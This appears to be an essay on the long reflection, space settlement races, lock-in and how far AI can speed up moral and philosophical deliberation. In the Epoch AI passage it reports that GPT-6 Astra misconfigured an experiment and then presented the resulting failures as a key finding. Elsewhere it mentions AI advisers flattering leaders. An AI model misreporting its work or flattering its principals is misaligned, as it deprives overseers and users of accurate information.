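The first allocation would last only if star systems were easy to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to think they would be. The distances are so great that an attack would take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. Defenders could also surround a system with a cloud of dust. For an attacker travelling at 99% of the speed of light, hitting one milligram of dust would release as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT. The attacker could slow down before reaching the cloud, but that would give the defenders more time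 to respond. These physical arguments are plausible, but MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, know of no standard discussion of the question, and they note that in popular fiction the attacker usually has the advantage in interstellar war.

Launching probes to other stars would settle who gives the probes instructions, but not necessarily how the stars are used. In MacAskill's description, the probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. Their owner could claim a star now and decide how to use it after a long reflection, which would make the star a form of flexible influence. But some probes might travel so far that no later message could reach them, and for those the values on board at departure would be final.

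Russia's history shows that owning something is different from deciding how it is used. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of the modern state's power to that land. Most of the land has stayed Russian through two changes of regime, although the values of the tsars who acquired it have lasted much less well.

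### The contest closer to Earth

Countries are already competing to reach the Moon's south pole first, because it probably has large amounts of water ice. Harvard's Belfer Center observes that reaching such a place first can give a country influence over who uses it later.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricts territorial claims by states. But *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) explains that a state's jurisdiction can still extend into space, because states must oversee their companies there and property in space remains its owner's. A company that covered the best sites with its equipment could gain much of what its government would get from a territorial claim.

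One company, SpaceX, already launches most of the mass that reaches orbit, with 2,330 tonnes in 2025, or 81% of the world's total, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026). Its much larger Starship rocket reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026, and deployed satellites, as Wall (2026) reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*.

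In a November 2026 podcast summarized in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. If everyone else kept launching 537 tonnes a year, SpaceX alone would have to launch about 53,000 tonnes a year to reach that share, 23 times what it launched in 2025. It had launched 1,683 tonnes in 2026 by November 14, slightly behind the previous year's pace. The 99% figure is a forecast of what Starship could make possible, and launches so far do not show a growing lead.

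Davidson and Parrack also discuss why an early lead in space might last. Good orbits are scarce, early arrivals get more practice, and industry that uses material already in space does not have to lift it from Earth. The leader might be able to shut its rivals out. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Such a contest could start for purely commercial reasons, such as the nearly constant sunlight available to data centers in orbit, though Forethought expects these data centers to depend on Starship bringing launch costs down to around $100 a kilogram or less.

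The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares SpaceX's position to the East India Company's control of sea routes. The comparison also suggests that governments can take back control. Britain took over the company's Indian possessions in 1858, although only after a major rebellion.

### What a year's delay costs, and whom

Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the value at stake, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. At his rate, a century of reflection would lose one ten-millionth of the total and a million years would lose about 0.1%, so humanity as a whole has very little reason to hurry.

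A single competitor may still have a strong reason to hurry. Suppose two powers could wait a century and then take half of the stars each, but either could get 90% by launching first. Each power loses 0.000005% of the total by waiting. It gains 40% of the total by launching first, which is eight million times as much, and it also has to worry that the other will reason the same way. The reason to hurry comes almost entirely from the first-come rule. If the powers had already agreed on an enforceable division, each would gain only the 0.000005% by launching early.

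To remove the incentive to race, though, they would have to settle the allocation early, and a fair allocation is one of the things reflection is supposed to work out. Christiano doubts that people could understand space well enough to agree directly on a good division. He thinks they could more realistically agree on a process of deliberation and accept whatever result it produces.

A head start also matters less over long distances. If one power launches probes at 99% of the speed of light and a rival launches a year later at 99.9%, which takes about 3.5 times as much energy per probe, the rival arrives first at every star more than about 110 light-years away. Even a ten-year lead would secure only the stars within about 1,100 light-years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. The leader could extend that range by launching faster probes, but the pressure to be first should still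 be strongest for the Solar System and nearby stars, where a temporary lead matters most. Those resources would be large enough to fight over, since the nearby stars number in the millions and the Sun alone gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

Christiano expects strong global coordination before anyone settles other stars, and thinks people will probably have abandoned the first-come, first-served rule by then. One of his reasons is that minds running at computer speed would have an enormous amount of thinking time to bargain. He is more worried about destructive technologies that will require coordination much earlier.

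He isn't optimistic, however, about a long reflection by ordinary humans. When a reader raised how slowly biological humans deliberate, he said he did not know whether a pause would last long enough for their deliberation to matter. He had imagined ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". AI systems could negotiate a peaceful division of the galaxy in a month. That would be a great success for coordination, but it would leave people little time to work out what they wanted.

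*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* takes a less hopeful view of coordination, arguing from precedents on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. But governments have never had so much to gain from one, and they would lose almost nothing by waiting if everyone waited. Verification may be a bigger obstacle. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, so nobody could do it secretly today. In an economy that used a thousand times as much energy, it would take only half a minute's supply and be easier to hide. A ban on launches would therefore be easiest to enforce before the industrial growth that makes it necessary.

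### Does history ever settle anything?

History gives some reason to expect future attempts at lock-in to fail, since empires have fallen, constitutions have lapsed, and later generations have rejected many of the moral certainties they inherited. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

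The analogy works only if something slows history down, as friction slows the ball. MacAskill argues that rulers have lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, made mistakes, or faced rivals and inventions they had not foreseen. Advanced AI might remove each of these causes.

In one of his examples, from 16th-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The reversal happened because Mary died without a Catholic heir. If she had lived for a thousand years, or had been able to design her successor, England might have stayed Catholic.

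Some past actions did have permanent effects. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe. Keeping one view in power for centuries has been very hard, but eliminating a rival view has been much easier. Later generations can revise what they inherit, but usually only by drawing on ideas that survived.

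The objection still has some force, because nobody has tried any of these methods with AGI, and a regime's opponents might also have good AI. Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of that argument's weakest points and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

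MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance of possible outcomes from their mean, so a fall of one third would narrow the typical spread, the standard deviation, by about 18%. He presents no calculation behind the estimate, and it depends partly on how soon AI transforms the world. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

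If he is right, most of the uncertainty about the value of the future will remain in 2100, and people still reflecting then would have a great deal left to decide. But this is an average, and possible futures differ widely. In some, AI arrives late and little is settled by 2100, while in others a few years of rapid progress determine who holds power, who owns the nearby resources and which minds exist.

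## Would a sheltered, AI-assisted reflection be fast enough and sound enough?

An agreement to slow down, or AI systems that compete on people's behalf, might protect people from competition for a while as they reflect. People would still have to finish reflecting before that protection failed, and end up with better views than they started with.

AI could do some of the work of reflection very quickly. It could survey everything written on a question, look for objections, model the effects of a proposed constitution and draft compromises for thousands of groups at once. Other parts may still move at a human pace. Someone who wants to know what it is like to grow old alongside digital minds has to spend decades doing it. People come to trust an adviser by seeing how its advice turns out, and voters need time to understand a proposal before their consent means much. Some moral changes have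 happened only after a generation grew up with the new idea.

### How much faster could it go?

If a reflection would take T years without AI, and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the reflection takes

T × (1 − f + f/s) years

Suppose that AI makes 80% of a 100-year reflection 100 times as fast. Those 80 years shrink to about ten months, but the other 20 years remain, so the reflection takes about 21 years. Infinitely fast AI would save only about ten more months.

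| Share of the work AI can accelerate | Length of a 100-year reflection at 10 times the speed | At 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 years | 50.5 years |
| 80% | 28 years | 21 years |
| 95% | 14.5 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 11 years | 2 years |

Nobody has measured how much of the work must be done at a human pace. Christiano had imagined people having at least ten years to reflect and had hoped for as much as a generation, but he doubts they would get even ten years. A 21-year reflection would fit within a generation but not within ten years. To finish in ten years, people could leave only about 9% of the work at a human pace, even if the rest went a hundred times faster. Christiano tentatively guesses that fast agreements would protect slow deliberators, in which case people might still have decades.

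The world would be changing faster too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a reflection shortened from 100 years to 21 would coincide with about 210 years of progress, about twice as much as the original, so people would be further behind events even though they finished sooner.

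MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of 1925–2025 in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also imagine all of history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

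Some of the slow work could go faster than it first appears. Different communities could try different ways of living at the same time. Developers could also test an AI forecaster without waiting for the future. They might train it only on data up to 2015, ask it about 2016, then add the 2016 data and ask about 2017. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this method could be difficult. At the extreme, an AI could work out what humans would conclude without consulting any living humans. Christiano expects people to accept that only when everyone is ready, many years after it becomes possible.

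AI can also add to the slow work by producing more arguments than people have time to judge. Academic philosophy already has this problem. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that AI has written some referees' reports. If referees leave the reading to AI, journals will review papers faster, but fewer people will have thought about them.

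### Can AI speed up philosophy as much as engineering?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate research most in fields that advance through pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. By that standard philosophy should do well, because it doesn't need such experiments, but mathematicians have a further advantage over philosophers because they can check a proof.

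On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz expected to learn a lot from the manuscripts, but thought they were so badly written that nobody could read them without AI help. Others can build on a correctly proven theorem even if few people understand the proof, but people have to understand a moral conclusion before it can change their minds for a good reason, so more of the work in ethics has to wait for people to understand it.

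AI does less well where nobody can check the answer mechanically. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks involving judgment. GPT-6 Astra gave the systems it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the systems' abilities.

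A person can catch that mistake by reading the experiment's settings, but it would be much harder to catch an AI that mistook a quirk of its own reasoning for a discovery about justice.

Political science falls somewhere between mathematics and ethics. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a method for answering it. In a blind comparison, human and AI graders judged the proposals against condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. GPT-4's methods beat Snyder's 9% of the time, but the methods of almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat his more often than not. The graders still found most of the models' questions less valuable than his.

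The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether models lack a sense of what matters or whether the field has no stable standard for them to meet. A long reflection would face the same doubt about its central questions. If people can't agree on what counts as a good answer, developers can't easily train an AI to produce one, and people can't easily tell when it has.

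Clay (2026) is more optimistic in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*. He and Caleb Ontiveros are developing Pensatura, an AI system meant to supply philosophical judgment quickly enough to inform important decisions. It records each argument's premises, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and the objections to both. A working prototype uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check formalized arguments. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true. For example, it can instantly confirm that if every mind that suffers has a claim to protection, and a certain digital mind suffers, then that digital mind has such a claim, but people would still disagree about whether it suffers.

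This is still useful, because people waste a lot of time on arguments whose conclusions don't follow. A permanent record of objections would also save each generation from rediscovering them.

Technological progress also has bottlenecks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to find a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Hall and Myers, by contrast, cite an analysis that found AI better than human experts at directing AI research. AI will probably still speed up technology more than moral inquiry, because engineers find out when a design fails, and that feedback can be used for training.

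### If philosophy stays hard

Dai has long made what he calls the argument from philosophical difficulty. A good long-run future seems to require correct answers to many very hard philosophical questions. Humanity could try to answer them before building advanced AI, or come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning and build that understanding into AI. AI might instead learn to do philosophy from humans. Humanity could also stop and reflect for thousands or millions of years, or AI could protect the users who care about philosophy until they find the answers. Dai thinks competition, human error and coordination failures make each of these approaches likely to go wrong.

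He argues that if AI learns philosophy by imitating people, it may reproduce their mistakes much faster, and that if it goes beyond them, people may be unable to tell its insights from its errors. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, stresses that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. AI companies already train models on critiques written by other models, which extends training beyond tasks with checkable answers. This may help with philosophy too, but only if the models writing the critiques can recognize good philosophy.

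People may also refuse to accept the results. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As they became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria to avoid giving AI credit, or they may have learned what its answers lacked. The sample is small, but in either case better AI output was not enough to gain their trust.

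Progress may also depend on money. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects philosophy to become capital-intensive, with AI driving a significant share of research, and he welcomes the change. During a race, though, groups that held back to reflect would have less money and computing power for philosophy than groups that deployed AI early.

### Which decisions can wait for better advice?

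People could postpone some questions until they have superintelligent advisers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this where later AI would make today's efforts pointless, but argues that some problems will arise before that advice is available, and that some opportunities to solve them will have passed by then.

| Question | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look for new drugs | Yes, if AI will soon speed up the search | Later AI would far outdo today's manual search |
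| How to govern nanotechnology and technology that shapes preferences | Mostly | Both will probably arrive late, though a few people should study them now |
| How to govern the settlement of other star systems | Yes, if states first agree not to launch | The agreement would give people time to use better advice |
| How to handle AI that disrupts public reasoning | No | It may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
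| How to stop a small group from seizing a country | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the group would then control later advisers |
| What rules to set for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting norms now that could shape later arsenals |

Waiting usually requires an interim rule, and for some questions no neutral rule exists. For example, companies may create digital minds before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer. A government that allows this risks causing suffering on a vast scale, while one that forbids it may lose an industry to its rivals. Either rule relies on a provisional answer to the question the government wanted to postpone, though it can still choose the rule that is easier to reverse.

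Good advice also has to reach people who will use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and may choose AI advisers the same way. An AI could flatter a president or question their assumptions, depending on the norms developers set beforehand. Terms of office last for years, so the first leaders to receive superintelligent advice may have won power long before it existed.

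One proposal for gaining time is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found more of the possible improvements in AI software now, fewer would remain for automated research to find all at once, and the fastest period of progress would be less extreme. People would also have longer to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions. The proposal is risky because it gives up time that people certainly have now for time that they might have later.

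### Competition as a check on error

Christiano admits that his proposal to separate deliberation from competition would remove an important check. Under the ideal version, a group's resources would not depend on how well it deliberated, so a community could spend a fortune on projects that nobody really liked without any competitor forcing it to stop.

Dai has a more basic concern, that very few people may know how to deliberate well without pressure from other societies. He argues that today's norms of good reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or catch up in living standards. Beliefs also work partly as signals of loyalty or status, so norms of reasoning can drift as clothing fashions do. New technology can also disrupt these norms, as Dai thinks cable news and social media have.

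Christiano himself offers communist China as a possible example, since it may have changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. If AI kept everyone fed, a society could hold absurd beliefs about farming without ever suffering a famine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly notes that false beliefs have tended to hurt people's chances of survival, and that this check on them could weaken. It adds that fascism was defeated by wars rather than by arguments.

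Christiano sees little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Violence and insecure property were essential to many of the cases of backsliding he can think of, and a sheltered reflection would prevent both. Dai replies that nobody can observe the far future, but he can see severe backsliding now. People close to him had become certain that a US election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it.

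The disagreement is about how readily people recover from bad ideas. Suppose many separate communities begin with good norms of reasoning, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing them. The share with good norms in later years depends on how often communities that lose them recover.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Share with good norms after 20 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
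| 10% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 39% | 9% |

These rates are invented, but they show why the length of the reflection matters. Dai's fears and Christiano's hopes lead to similar results over 20 years but opposite results over centuries. A shorter reflection allows less drift, unless AI also speeds up cultural change. If both losses and recoveries happened ten times as fast, the bottom row would fall to 19% within 20 years.

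AI might help people recover. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same ability would also help manipulators, and people who know this may become suspicious of every argument, including good ones, which would make recovery rarer.

Dai thinks failures of deliberation will probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that we will lose about 10% to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thinks competition might halve the easy losses but would not prevent most of the hard ones. By his figures, removing competition would add about five percentage points to the loss. Neither man presents a calculation, so the numbers mainly reflect how worried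 each of them is.

Christiano considers bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, with perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment. He guesses that delaying space settlement loses only a billionth of the total value per year. At that rate, waiting up to ten million years would be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if it avoided losing one percentage point of that value to bad thinking. Rivalry and the danger of catastrophe are much better reasons to hurry.

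### The stagnation objection

A critic of the long reflection argues that halting physical progress would make people worse at moral thinking. Engineering and commerce reward people who follow evidence, punish those who don't, and raise the status of careful reasoning throughout a society. Moral questions may also depend on facts. For example, people learned part of what freedom is worth by seeing what happened when others had it.

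Without growth, the critic continues, one person could gain only at another's expense. Ambitious people would turn from production to politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Ideas would then spread because they were enjoyable or flattering, or because rejecting them was dangerous. A ban on lying would not prevent this, since people could still avoid unwelcome thoughts or rerun an analysis until it gave the approved answer. He cites Japan, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries without, to his knowledge, making any great intellectual advance.

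One isolated country is weak evidence, especially since its rulers were not trying to improve anyone's ethics. The objection also applies less to Ord's version, which allows ordinary progress, and the critic concedes that the proposal may not forbid growth. The better reply is that competition corrects practical errors much more reliably than moral ones. A firm loses money when it misjudges its customers, but it may earn more by mistreating people who cannot resist. Slavery, for example, survived for thousands of years among states and merchants who competed fiercely, partly because it was profitable.

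Decoupling would keep the economy growing, but it only partly answers the objection. If AI did all the engineering and trading, the economy would stay in close contact with reality, but its owners would not. Dai also points out that people now argue partly to gain status, allies and better careers. Nobody knows what would motivate them to argue well once AI handled most of the competition for resources.

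A reader of the critic's essay adds that many people become devoted altruists because they see urgent suffering. If the reflection began after humanity had solved its worst problems, fewer people would form their values that way. The reader calls this neither good nor bad, but it means that living in a safe world would itself influence which values people choose.

The critic concludes that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and even settlement of other galaxies, rather than before them. The case for continued growth is fairly strong, but the case for early settlement is much weaker, because people could get practical feedback from the Solar System for a very long time before they had to do anything irreversible beyond it.

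### Keeping the check without the race

Christiano's first remedy is to let people compete in safer ways. States could compete to be the best place to live instead of fighting wars, and migration would show which had succeeded. MacAskill also counts migration as some evidence that one society is better than another.

The stagnation critic finds two weaknesses in using migration as evidence about a society. First, a society might be pleasant because it lives off others, for example by extorting money from them or relying on immigrants to replace the children it doesn't have. Second, MacAskill has suggested that rules might have to limit each country's population so that none could dominate the rest. The most attractive country might then have to close its borders, and migration would stop providing evidence about it.

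Migration also reflects only what migrants care about. The most comfortable country on Earth might depend on billions of digital workers who suffer and can't leave. Safe competition would reward that country, just as older kinds of competition rewarded slave owners. Safe competition can expose bad government, but people would need other ways to notice the suffering of those who can't vote or leave.

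His second remedy is to restrict some choices temporarily and relax the restrictions once people have shown a reasonably high level of competence. For example, he favors limits on binding commitments because he thinks most of the easy losses would come from people making a mistaken view permanent. This remedy fits the problem well, because a community that stays free to change its mind can recover from bad reasoning, even if slowly.

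Deciding who has become competent is difficult. Examiners could fairly score a test of general knowledge or forecasting skill, but people might pass it and still reason badly about ethics. Whoever set a test of sound moral judgment would already have to know some of the answers. Putting an expiry date on the restrictions would avoid the need for a test, but they might lapse before people were ready.

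Careful deliberators could also imitate the check that competition provides. Christiano suggests that they look for choices that would make them lose to rivals in open competition, then ask whether they still endorse those choices. A community might decide that it was right to give up wealth to treat digital minds well, but find no such justification for a project that nobody liked. AI could run these comparisons easily, without anyone having to lose a war or go hungry, but the communities that most need them would probably be the least likely to try them.
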